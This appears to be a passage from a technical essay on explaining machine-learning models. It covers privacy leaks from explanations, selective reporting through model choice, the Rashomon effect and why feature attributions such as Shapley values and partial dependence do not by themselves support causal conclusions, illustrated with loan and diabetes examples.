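Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that explanations calculated from a model's gradients can leak a significant amount of information to outsiders about whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. The survival model in an earlier section was trained on hospitalised Covid-19 patients, so anyone who knew that a man's record was in its training data would know that he had been in hospital with Covid-19.

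Explanations that show similar past cases disclose records directly. A lender can reduce the risk by giving applicants short explanations of their own decisions, limiting the number of explanations that one person can request, and letting only auditors bound by confidentiality see the details. It can also train the model with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one record affects the result. But the noise makes it harder to study small groups, for which auditors already have too little data.

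### Choosing a convenient model

An analyst can mislead people without falsifying anything. In the earlier dataset, where all women worked part-time and all men full-time, a model that used only hours and one that used only sex gave identical scores. But the interventional Shapley value of sex for a woman was zero in the hours model and −0.2 in the sex model. A lender who had trained both could keep the hours model and truthfully report that it did not use sex, although women's scores would be just as low.

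*X Hacking* (Rahul Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues, 2024) shows that analysts can automate the search for a model that performs well and has the explanation they want. The practice is named after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one that gives a significant result. Analysts can similarly choose among surrogates, since Shamsabadi and colleagues note that several can imitate a model equally well but show different gaps between groups.

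Having a choice of models can also help, because a lender can pick the one with the smallest disparity. To discourage selective reporting, a regulator could ask lenders to decide how they will choose and explain a model before they see any explanations, and to record the models they train. Lenders could also report the range of attributions across all the models that performed about equally well. In the example, a range from −0.2 to 0 would show that the attribution of zero depended on which model the lender picked.

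### Who should see which explanation

Auditors need the most access, including the ability to submit test applications and see past decisions together with protected attributes. Explanations are mainly useful to them for deciding what to test. Deck and colleagues cite researchers who consider explanations unnecessary in fairness audits, and they are clearly unnecessary for measuring a gap in outcomes. Regulators also need the records of searches and rejected models, which are the best protection against masking and selective reporting. The public can learn a lot from approval rates by group, if the groups are large enough to protect individuals. Publishing every interaction would increase the risks of masking and privacy leaks.

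People affected by a decision are the least able to detect bias or a misleading explanation. Deck and colleagues report a proof that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is truthful. They also describe an experiment suggesting that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. A rejected loan applicant can use an explanation to correct a wrong income figure, but needs an auditor to find out whether the lender treats similar people differently.

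Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

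Under Article 113 of the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from August 2, 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it appears to have kept its original date. But because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, it is less clear whether a refused borrower can already rely on it. The article also does not expressly entitle the borrower to learn how the lender treated anyone else.

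## Why a model's interactions need not be the world's

Suppose an auditor submits test applications and confirms that the hypothetical lender marks down only women who work part-time. This shows what the model does, but not that part-time work makes women default on loans, though a reader of the explanation could easily conclude this. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model audit, which examines a model, from scientific inference, which uses a model to learn about the world, and argues that many disputes about explanation methods come from confusing these goals.

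An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts, laws or ethical standards, while a scientist wants to learn from the model and should rely on it only after several rounds of auditing. An auditor may also care how the model treats combinations of features that never occur, but a scientist can learn nothing about the world from those cases.

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a scientist could learn from a perfect model. If the model is meant to minimise squared error, it predicts the average outcome among cases with the same features, E[Y | X = x]. Under other common measures of error, it predicts the median, the most likely outcome or the full set of probabilities. All of these follow from P(Y | X), which describes how outcomes are associated with features. So even a perfect model contains only associations, and explaining it can't add causal information.

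One example uses data on Portuguese students. A neural network predicted maths grades from all the available features with a squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based only on the grade in Portuguese. The researchers averaged the network's predictions over students with each Portuguese grade to estimate how the two grades are related. The estimate was reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but few students had grades outside that range. Most of the uncertainty came from the network, not the averaging. The analysis doesn't show whether improving a student's Portuguese would improve their maths.

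### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Real models are not perfect, and the data may not determine which interactions they contain. Suppose the lender's records include almost no part-time men. Among the others, 80% of full-time men, 80% of full-time women and 40% of part-time women repay. If a model gives part-time men a score of s, its interaction contrast is

0.4 − 0.8 − s + 0.8 = 0.4 − s

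With s = 0.8, the contrast is −0.4 and the model penalises part-time work only for women. With s = 0.4, the contrast is zero and the model penalises part-time work for everyone. Suppose part-time men are 1% of the records, the other three groups are equally large, and 80% of part-time men repay. The model with no interaction then has a mean squared error only 0.0016 higher, less than 1% of the total. If the records contain no part-time men, the two models are equally accurate.

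Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, looked for such disagreement in models that predict reoffending from the Broward County data. They used 7,214 defendants and six features. To score a pair of features, they shuffled both, measured how much the model's error rose, and subtracted the rises from shuffling each feature alone. They then searched for alternatives to a neural network in three ways. They retrained it from different random starting weights, altered the trained weights, and ran a "greedy" search that rescaled the inputs until the error reached the tolerance of 0.05. These are some of the ranges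 of scores, in thousandths:

| Pair | Retraining | Altered weights | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.20 to 0.16 | −2.2 to 0.6 |
| Race and prior crimes | −0.01 to 0.02 | −0.29 to 0.23 | −1.5 to 6.7 |
| Race and current charge | −0.02 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.27 | −7.2 to 2.2 |
| Gender and current charge | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.35 to 0.21 | −13.6 to 3.7 |

The ranges for all 15 pairs included zero under every search, so the sign of each score depended on which model the analyst used. The greedy search's range for gender and current charge was nearly 480 times as wide as the range from retraining. An analyst who retrains a model a few times and gets stable results may therefore have seen only a small part of the set.

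The experiment is better evidence that interactions can differ between models than of how much they differ. The tolerance of 0.05 is more than three times the largest interaction score, so a model could lose far more accuracy than any of these interactions contributed and still count as equally good. The scores also measure something slightly different from the contrasts used so far. With squared error, for example, even an additive model gets nonzero scores if its features are correlated.

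The search method also matters for single features. Li and colleagues compared their search with an earlier one that used the same data, logistic model and tolerance, and the two searches produced ranges for the importance of prior crimes that did not overlap.

They also generated data from a known function of 40 features and trained a network that predicted the outcome accurately. A standard method for detecting interactions scored only 0.56 on this network, where 0.5 is chance. When they searched the Rashomon set, each pair they examined had a high interaction score in at least one model. They take this as a sign that other models can make up for what one model misses. But one of the four pairs they plot does not interact in the true function, so the set contains false interactions as well as true ones. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes the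 general approach as "hoping that some of these models reflect the underlying DGP" (data-generating process), but this gives no way to identify which models do.

Newer work finds similar disagreement in other fields. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity identify different genes as important. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models that differed only in their starting weights often had markedly different attributions. Widening the set to include slightly less accurate models did not substantially change how well their explanations agreed.

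Checking every model that performs well is rarely possible. Ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four (Li, Barnard and Deng, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, 2024). The sampler in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) found at least as wide a range of attributions as exhaustive methods did, using up to about 100 times fewer models.

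Inaccurate models cause simpler problems. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict pure noise from 20 unrelated features. Shapley values correctly showed that the model used the features, although none of them improved predictions on new data. They also fitted a linear model to data whose true function included the term −5x₁x₂. The linear model had no interactions, so explaining it could not reveal this one. Testing on new data exposes both problems, but it does not help an analyst choose between equally accurate models.

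### Three worlds with the same records

Now assume that the lender has unlimited records, with plenty of people in all four groups, and that its model reproduces the recorded repayment rates exactly. They are 40% for part-time women and 80% for everyone else. Every accurate model then has the same contrast of −0.4. At least three different worlds could have produced these records:

- Part-time work makes women default. The part-time jobs open to women are so insecure that taking one cuts a woman's chance of repaying from 80% to 40%. Men's part-time jobs do not have this problem.
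- Caring for a relative leads to both part-time work and defaults. Half of the women are carers and none of the men are. Among women, 90% of carers and 10% of the others work part-time. Carers repay 35% of the time and other women 85%, regardless of their hours. This gives 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 85% = 40% for part-time women and 80% for full-time women.
- Staff record defaults unequally. In every group, 80% of people repay. But staff record a default when a part-time woman pays a few days late, and overlook the same delay by anyone else. Half of the part-time women who repay get a false default this way.

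The repayment rates for part-time women are:

| World | Recorded | True | True if the same women worked full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time work makes women default | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Caring leads to both | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Staff record defaults unequally | 40% | 80% | 80% |

The features and recorded outcomes are the same in all three worlds, so the lender trains the same model. Partial dependence, the H-statistic, Shapley values and interaction indices depend only on the model and the data, so they are the same too. Neither a better explanation method nor more records of the same kind could show which world the lender is in. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) makes the general point that causal information usually cannot be recovered from observations alone.

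The differences matter to anyone who acts on the explanation. If part-time work makes women default, a programme that moves them into full-time jobs will reduce defaults. If caring is responsible, the programme won't reduce defaults, and the lender is also giving a score of 0.4 to the one in ten part-time women who are not carers, even though they repay 85% of the time. If the records are wrong, the lender is turning away good customers and should first address how its own staff keep records.

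An experiment might not settle the matter. Suppose a researcher moves randomly chosen women from part-time to full-time work and measures the result using the lender's records. Recorded repayment would rise from 40% to 80% if part-time work makes women default, but it would rise by the same amount if staff overlook late payments by full-time women. The result would differ only if caring duties explained the defaults.

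Records can be biased when they include only the outcomes that someone noticed. Data on reoffending, for example, usually record new arrests or charges, not crimes. Suppose we divide people into four groups by age and district, and 30% of each group reoffend. Police detect 80% of the reoffending by young people in one heavily patrolled district, but only 50% in the other three groups. The recorded rate is then 24% for that group and 15% for the others. An accurate model of the records has an interaction of 9 percentage points between age and district, although people's behaviour has none. Testing the model on new records would not reveal the problem, because those records have the same bias.

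### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

In the three worlds, the interaction at least reflects something that the records got wrong or left out. A model can also contain a strong effect that has no counterpart in the world even when the records are correct and complete. Martin and Haufe give an example in which a patient ignores the doctor's request not to eat before a blood test. The patient's blood glucose is

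G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of the patients have diabetes. Breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25, whether or not the patient has diabetes. Breakfast therefore has no effect on diabetes, and the probability of diabetes given C alone is still 15%.

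A model that predicts diabetes from G and C has to work backwards from this equation. Let r = G − 85 − 0.4·C be the part of the glucose reading that breakfast does not explain. It averages 0 without diabetes and 40 with it. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities is

[r² − (r − 40)²]/200 = 0.4r − 8

Adding the prior log-odds, ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73, gives the log-odds of diabetes:

0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.73

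Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 140. After a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, we would expect about 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so the probability of diabetes is 0.935. After a breakfast with 110 grams, we would expect 129 without diabetes and 169 with it, so the probability is 0.005. The larger breakfast accounts for most of the high reading, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. Glucose is a collider, meaning that breakfast and diabetes both affect it, so holding it fixed makes them appear related.

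Shapley values reproduce this pattern. The glucose reading of 140 alone gives a probability of 0.614. For the patient who ate 110 grams, the observational Shapley value of carbohydrate is −0.30. This is the average of its effect alone, which is zero, and its effect once the glucose reading is known, which is 0.005 − 0.614. The interventional value is also negative. Both values correctly describe the model, which has to subtract the effect of breakfast to interpret the glucose reading, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that breakfast protects against diabetes.

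Under the formula, changing an entry on a form can also affect the prediction very differently from changing the thing it describes. If someone changes the recorded breakfast from 60 to 110 grams and leaves the glucose reading at 140, the predicted probability falls from 0.935 to 0.005. But if the patient had really eaten another 50 grams, the reading would have been 20 points higher. The log-odds would then have changed by 0.4 × 20 − 0.16 × 50 = 0, and the prediction would have stayed at 0.935.

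Most readers know that a large breakfast does not cure diabetes, so they can spot the error. They would lack that knowledge if the feature were an unfamiliar gene or chemical. Martin and Haufe point out that a feature can also get a negative value because it really reduces the outcome, and the chart alone does not show which explanation applies. Their version of the Shapley value avoids this error but needs a causal diagram.

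### Interactions that depend on the scale

The glucose equation has no interaction between breakfast and diabetes, and the log-odds formula has none between glucose and breakfast. If the model outputs a probability, however, glucose and breakfast interact strongly:

| | Log-odds | Probability | Decision at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 120, C = 60 | −5.33 | 0.005 | No |
| G = 120, C = 110 | −13.33 | 0.000002 | No |
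| G = 140, C = 60 | 2.67 | 0.935 | Yes |
| G = 140, C = 110 | −5.33 | 0.005 | No |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −0.93 | −1 |

At a reading of 120, the probability is already almost zero, so the larger breakfast can lower it by no more than 0.005. At 140, the larger breakfast lowers it by 0.93. The log-odds fall by 8 in both cases. So whether glucose and breakfast interact depends on whether the effect is measured in probability or log-odds.

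A clinic that wants to know how many patients to recall should use probabilities or decisions. But a claim that two causes reinforce each other in the body needs better support than a contrast that disappears when the analyst changes the scale. Readers also need to know which scale the explanation used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a checklist for papers that report attributions. The first item is to state the exact output, such as a raw score or a probability.

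The lender's interaction is more robust because it remains under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. The choice of scale therefore can't be its source, but all three worlds are still possible.

### Causes that disappear from the model

A model can also give little or no weight to real causes. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated 10,000 records with eight predictors of an outcome Y. One predictor, X, had a correlation of 0.92 with Y. Each additional unit of X lowered a second variable, D, by 2, and each additional unit of D lowered Y by 1, so raising X by one unit raised Y by 2. Another predictor, K, also affected Y directly. D caused G, Y caused H, which was almost a copy of Y, and C caused X.

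Vowels trained several models and rated the importance of each predictor, then removed predictors and repeated the process:

| Predictors removed | Most important in linear regression | Most important in a random forest, by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| None | K, H, D | H |
| H | K, D | C, D |
| H and D | X, G | G |

With all the predictors available, the linear regression and the neural network both gave X almost no importance. X affected Y only through D, so it added almost no information about Y to a model that already had D, K and H. In the linear regression, X became important only after Vowels removed H and D, and the neural network behaved similarly. X's effect on Y was the same throughout, but a researcher looking for risk factors could have included or dismissed X depending on which other columns were in the dataset.

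Molnar and colleagues show the opposite error. They simulated data with five features and fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variance in the outcome Y:

0.329·x₁ + 0.323·x₂ − 0.327·x₃ + 0.342·x₄ + 0.334·x₅

The weights are almost equal in size, but x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause Y. Three equally noisy estimates of Y would produce these weights. The first is x₁ + x₂, which predicts Y from its causes. The second is x₅, which is an effect of Y. The third is x₄ − x₃, because x₄ is an effect of both Y and x₃. The best estimate averages all three, which gives each feature a weight of about 1/3 in size. The weight of x₃ is negative for the same reason as the weight of breakfast.

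Both simulations are linear, but interactions can disappear in the same way. Suppose part-time work gives women, but not men, a low income, and low income cuts the chance of repaying from 80% to 40%. Sex and hours then interact in the world, because moving from part-time to full-time work would raise women's chance of repaying but not men's. But a model that includes income may use only income to predict repayment. If an auditor changes sex or hours on the form and leaves income the same, the model's score doesn't change, so its interaction between sex and hours is zero. The auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that sex and hours have no combined effect on defaults.

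### How often people read explanations causally

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in published applied papers:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They write that no standard attribution method supports any of these statements without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This seems too strict for the first, which an analyst can check by changing the input. The second can be false even as a description of the model. In the diabetes example, carbohydrate has an attribution of −0.30 for the patient who ate 110 grams, but entering one more gram lowers the probability by less than 0.001. Only the third statement is about the world, and all the models in this section could mislead an analyst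 about it.

Many papers warn against interpreting their explanations causally. *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students* states that SHAP values describe contributions to predictions, not causal effects, and that its interaction values do not describe real psychological networks. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with brain haemorrhage, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis". The section warns that SHAP does not infer causality, but a reader who sees only the heading could think it does.

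Researchers also use explanations in ways that invite a causal reading. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of machine learning for brain disorders, notes that researchers often use methods like SHAP to find new risk factors. Vowels gives similar examples from psychology, genetics, epidemiology and drug discovery, and says he has used explanations this way himself.

There appears to be no review that counts how often papers misread explanations causally, though papers have many opportunities to do so. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, a review of 76 publications, found that 63 used SHAP, but it does not show how many drew causal conclusions from it. The closest precedent for such a count is *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021), which checked whether observational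 studies published in *The BMJ* in 2018 used causal language consistently, and could compare the published papers with the submitted versions and the reviewers' reports. A similar review of papers that use SHAP could also check whether each causal claim came with a causal diagram or an experiment.

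## Assumptions that allow a causal conclusion

Partial dependence can show what an intervention would do in the world if three conditions hold. The model must estimate the average outcome well for every combination of features. The remaining features must block every non-causal path between the chosen features and the outcome. None of the remaining features may be an effect of the chosen ones. This result comes from the observation in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2021) that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 to estimate causal effects without an experiment.

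### The adjustment formula

A back-door path is a chain of arrows between a feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature. If caregiving leads to part-time work and missed payments, then part-time work ← caregiving → missed payments is a back-door path, and holding caregiving fixed blocks it.

Let s be the values of the chosen features and c the values of the remaining ones. The derivation has four steps:

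1. By ordinary averaging, E[Y | do(s)] = Σ E[Y | do(s), c] · P(c | do(s)), where the sum runs over all values of c.
2. The chosen features do not affect the remaining ones, so P(c | do(s)) = P(c).
3. The remaining features block every back-door path, so among people with the same c, setting s has the same result as observing it: E[Y | do(s), c] = E[Y | s, c].
4. If the model is good, its output f(s, c) is close to E[Y | s, c].

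Together, these give E[Y | do(s)] ≈ Σ f(s, c) · P(c), which is the partial dependence.

In the caring example from the first section, half of the applicants are carers, who miss payments 30% of the time, compared with 10% for others. A model that includes both caring and hours has a partial dependence of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20% for both part-time and full-time work, which correctly shows that hours have no effect. The raw rates of 26% and 14% are averages of the same predictions, but weighted by the share of carers among part-timers or full-timers instead of in the whole population.

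The result would also distinguish two of the three worlds in the previous section, in all of which the records show a repayment rate of 40% for part-time women. Suppose the lender also records who is a carer and, for part-time and full-time work separately, averages its predicted repayment rates over all women, half of whom are carers. If caring leads to both part-time work and defaults, both averages are 60%. If part-time work itself makes women default, the averages are 40% for part-time work and 80% for full-time work. But they are also 40% and 80% if staff record defaults unequally, because the adjustment estimates effects on recorded rather than actual repayment.

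Holding more features fixed does not always remove confounding. Suppose caring affects hours and repayment, age affects hours and caring, and wealth affects caring and repayment. Holding caring fixed blocks the path that runs only through caring. But caring is also a collider between age and wealth, so holding it fixed opens the path hours ← age → caring ← wealth → repayment. The analyst has to hold age or wealth fixed as well to block that path. Zhao and Hastie use a diagram with this structure to show that holding a feature fixed can block one path and open another.

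Zhao and Hastie also applied partial dependence to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution did not affect the other features, such as crime, and that these features blocked all back-door paths. Prices seemed insensitive to pollution up to a fairly high level, where they dropped. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to a missing confounder. In data on 398 car models, three types of model gave different results for how fuel economy changes with acceleration, so even the first condition can be hard to meet. Zhao and Hastie conclude that partial dependence can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

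### Setting two features at once

The derivation allows s to contain more than one feature, so joint partial dependence can estimate the effect of setting two features together. Its interaction contrast is then a causal interaction, which is how much the effect of changing one feature depends on the value we set for the other.

For example, suppose half of the applicants are carers and, whatever their jobs, carers repay 50% of the time and other applicants 90%. Seventy percent of carers have part-time temporary jobs, and 10% have each of the other three combinations of hours and contract. Among people who are not carers, 10% have part-time temporary jobs and 30% have each of the other combinations. The records then show a repayment rate of 55% for part-time temporary workers and 80% for each other group, an interaction contrast of −25 percentage points. A model that omits caring status would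 reproduce this interaction. If the model includes it, joint partial dependence is 70% in all four cells and the contrast is correctly zero.

A causal interaction needs stronger conditions than the effect of one feature:

- The remaining features have to block the back-door paths of both chosen features. A hidden common cause of contract type and repayment can spoil the result even if nothing confounds hours.
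- No remaining feature may be an effect of either one.
- The data must cover all four cells at every combination of the remaining features. With ten yes-or-no features remaining, this means 4,096 combinations. If the example had no part-time temporary workers who were not carers, the model would have to guess their repayment rate. A guess of 90% would give the correct contrast of zero, but a guess of 50% would give −20 points.
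- The interventions must be well defined, and the analyst must specify whether one person's intervention can affect another person's outcome. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, include these requirements in their list of standard assumptions for joint interventions.

The model must also estimate the interaction well, and good overall accuracy does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with few part-time men, leaving out the interaction raised the error by less than 1%.

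Another problem can arise when one chosen feature affects a confounder of the other. Suppose part-time work lowers income, and low income leads people into temporary contracts and makes them miss payments. Leaving income out of the model confounds the effect of the contract, but including it means that partial dependence misses any effect hours have through income. The analyst instead has to average over the incomes people would have at each level of hours, which requires a second model for income.

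It is easier to show that hours affect women and men differently. The analyst can compute the partial dependence of hours separately for each sex, averaging over the other features of people of that sex. This requires the causal conditions only for hours, since nobody intervenes on sex. However, it does not show that sex causes the difference.

### When a remaining feature is on the causal path

In the caring example, working hours would affect missed payments if part-time work led to caring instead of the reverse. Suppose half of the applicants work part-time and, because they have more time, 80% of them end up looking after a relative, compared with 20% of full-timers. As before, only caring directly affects missed payments. The records are exactly the same as when caring led to part-time work, so the model and its flat partial dependence for hours are also the same. But moving everyone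 from full-time to part-time work would raise the rate of missed payments from 14% to 26%.

Partial dependence misses this effect because it changes hours and leaves caring as it was. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024) prove in *Causal Dependence Plots* that, for any causal diagram of the features, partial dependence shows a "natural direct effect" on the model's output. This is the effect of changing one feature while each person's other features keep their actual values. They say the result's most important limitation is that it applies only to the model's output. The direct effect on the real outcome can differ.

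To show the total effect on the output, they let the other features respond. In their main example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise  S = F − P² + noise

They calculate the total effect of changing P as follows:

1. Work out the noise in each record. A record with P = 1 and F = 2.1 has noise of 0.1 in F, because 2 × 1³ = 2.
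2. Set P to a new value, keep the noise, and recalculate everything that P affects. For P = 0.5, funding becomes 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.
3. Run the model on the new values, and average the results over all records.

For this record, a perfect model's prediction falls from 1.1 to 0.1. Partial dependence would instead hold funding at 2.1, and the prediction would rise to 1.85. So lower parental income reduces salaries overall but raises them at fixed funding. A random forest trained on such data got the direct effect wrong, because its predictions fell when parental income fell and funding stayed the same.

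Total and direct effects can also have opposite signs in real data. Zhao and Hastie found that Boston houses further from employment centres were more expensive overall, but predicted prices fell with distance when the other features were held fixed. Loftus and colleagues predicted the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other proteins. The prediction rose with the protein PKA when the proteins it affects could respond, and fell when they were held fixed. Partial dependence, accumulated local effects and Shapley values all showed only the fall.

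Loftus and colleagues also define plots that show only the indirect effect, or that hold some features at values the analyst chooses. These choices matter when a feature interacts with one it affects. Suppose part-time work directly adds 20 percentage points to a carer's chance of missing a payment and nothing to anyone else's. If half of all people are carers, partial dependence, which averages over everyone, gives 10 points. For a yes-or-no feature, accumulated local effects can instead average over people whose value is 0. Zhao (2024), in a talk on Apley's paper, points out that this matches the standard formula for a natural direct effect. If 0 means full-time work and 20% of full-time workers are carers, the direct effect is 4 points.

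Zhao also gives an example in which the causal diagram determines whether a feature matters. Two features are each randomly +1 or −1, and the model outputs the second. Changing the first affects the output only if the first influences the second. If the second is the product of the first and a hidden random sign, changing the first would reverse the output for everyone, yet the records would look the same as if the first had no effect on the second.

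### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Several versions of the Shapley value use a causal diagram. We can compare them on the two diagrams for hours and caring, which produce the same records. A part-time carer has a 30% chance of missing a payment, 10 points above average. The table gives the points that each method assigns to hours and to caring:

| Method | Caring leads to part-time work | Part-time work leads to caring |
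|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Observational Shapley | 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 and 10 | 6 and 4 |
| Causal Shapley; do-Shapley | 0 and 10 | 3 and 7 |
| cc-Shapley | 3 and 10 | 3 and 7 |

The first two methods use no diagram, so they give the same answer in both columns.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in 2020, average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method gives up the symmetry axiom and can work with partial causal knowledge. A cause gets all the credit for its effects through other features. These values suit someone who wants to know where a prediction originated, but they can make an intermediate cause look unimportant.

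Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues also proposed in 2020, keep all the orders but change the value function. The value of a set of features is the model's average output after an intervention on those features, including the effects of the intervention on other variables. do-Shapley values replace the model's output with the real outcome, so v(S) is E[Y | do(S)] minus the average outcome. The two methods give the same values in the table because the model is accurate. With an inaccurate model, causal Shapley values describe how the model's output would respond to the intervention, while do-Shapley values describe how the real outcome would respond.

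With d features, do-Shapley values require 2^d interventional averages, but many of these are equal. If part-time work affects payments only through caring, then setting both features has the same result as setting caring alone. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) use the diagram to find which averages are equal, and their computing time grows in proportion to the number of distinct averages. If 20 features form a single chain leading to the outcome, there are about 20 distinct averages instead of over a million. In the worst diagrams, all 2^d averages are distinct. Witter, Parafita and colleagues also prove that if the data and diagram determine the averages for interventions on single features, they determine all the others.

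Witter and colleagues show how to adapt their method to Shapley interaction indices, but a nonzero index does not always mean that two features reinforce or weaken each other. If part-time work leads to caring, v is 6 points for hours, 10 for caring and 10 for both, so the interaction index is 10 − 6 − 10 = −6. The index is negative because hours have their effect through caring, so the two effects overlap. Setting both features directly gives a contrast of 30 − 10 − 30 + 10 = 0. The analyst needs this contrast to find a causal interaction in the sense used above.

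### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley ("causal context" Shapley) to work also when the outcome causes some of the features, as diabetes raises blood glucose. If all the features are symptoms, their do-Shapley values are zero, because changing a symptom does not change the disease. cc-Shapley observes the feature of interest and intervenes only on the other features in S:

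E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

It then averages these differences over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights.

The main theoretical result is that a feature with no open path to the outcome always gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. Observing a collider can open a path, but intervening on it removes the arrows into it, so no path opens. The breakfast in the previous section therefore gets zero, while its causal Shapley value is still negative. In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, while cc-Shapley values showed the expected increase in risk. In Martin and Haufe's test on 3,000 random linear systems, observing a second feature that was mostly a collider usually changed the apparent importance of the first, but intervening on it did not.

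A nonzero cc-Shapley value does not mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. If caring leads to part-time work, hours have no effect on payments but still get 3 points in the table, because the method only observes hours and part-timers are more likely to be carers. The values in that case add up to 13 points instead of 10, so they are not shares of the prediction either.

cc-Shapley also assumes a known diagram with no hidden common causes, and it is slow. The basic method fits two models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features, which could mean about 21 million models for 20 features. Martin and Haufe did not study faster approximations.

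### A score for joint interventions

The Causal Attribution Score (CAS), which Georgiades and Varnava introduced in August 2026, starts from a list of possible actions instead of a list of features. For each set of actions, the analyst estimates a person's expected outcome if those actions take place and the others do not. Ordinary Shapley values then divide the effect of taking all the actions among the individual actions. Each action's score is the absolute value of its share divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the shares. Georgiades and Varnava stress that the score is a way of reporting effects, not a new Shapley value.

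When the actions don't interact, the scores are the normalised effects of the single actions, but those effects can be misleading when the actions do interact. In simulations with three actions and known effects, scores that accounted for interactions had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for scores based on one action at a time. The advantage grew with stronger interactions and disappeared when there were none.

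The score still does not show which actions interact. Suppose payment reminders and flexible due dates each do nothing alone, but together raise repayment by 10 points. Each gets a score of 50%, the same as if each raised repayment by 5 points on its own. A lender that could afford only one would gain nothing in the first case and 5 points in the second. The scores would also be 50% if the total effect were only 0.1 points, so Georgiades and Varnava advise keeping the original effects when choosing an action.

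A variant of CAS looks for features that change the size of one action's effect, a kind of interaction. In data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting the length of unemployment but second for explaining differences in the bonus's effect. The second ranking may be unstable because these effects were hard to estimate. For one typical person, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main analysis but averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.120.

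### Learning the causal structure from data

Analysts often have no causal diagram. Causal SHAP, by Ng and colleagues, uses the PC algorithm to estimate one. The algorithm starts with lines between all variables, removes those between variables that are independent once others are fixed, and then adds arrowheads where the remaining pattern allows. A second algorithm estimates how strongly each feature affects the outcome. Causal SHAP weights the Shapley contributions by these strengths and rescales them so that they add up to the prediction.

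Often several diagrams fit the data equally well, as both diagrams for hours and caring do. The effect of part-time work on missed payments is 0 in one and 12 points in the other. Causal SHAP uses mean effects across such candidates, but a mean of 6 points would be wrong whichever diagram is correct.

Ng and colleagues simulated data in which smoking and stress cause both lung cancer and coffee drinking. Causal SHAP correctly gave coffee a value of zero. But if the model does use coffee, zero is the wrong description of the model, and the rescaling assigns coffee's contribution to smoking and stress. On two medical datasets, Causal SHAP was slightly better than the alternatives at ranking features by how much they helped prediction. For irritable bowel syndrome, its score was 0.8594, against 0.8589 for the next best method, with standard deviations of over 0.02. This doesn't show that it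 found causes, since features that are not causes can also help prediction.

Causal SHAP also assumes there are no hidden common causes. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises earlier causal explanation methods for making a similar assumption about features and predictions. It argues that this assumption fails when an explanation uses broad, interpretable features instead of individual inputs such as pixels.

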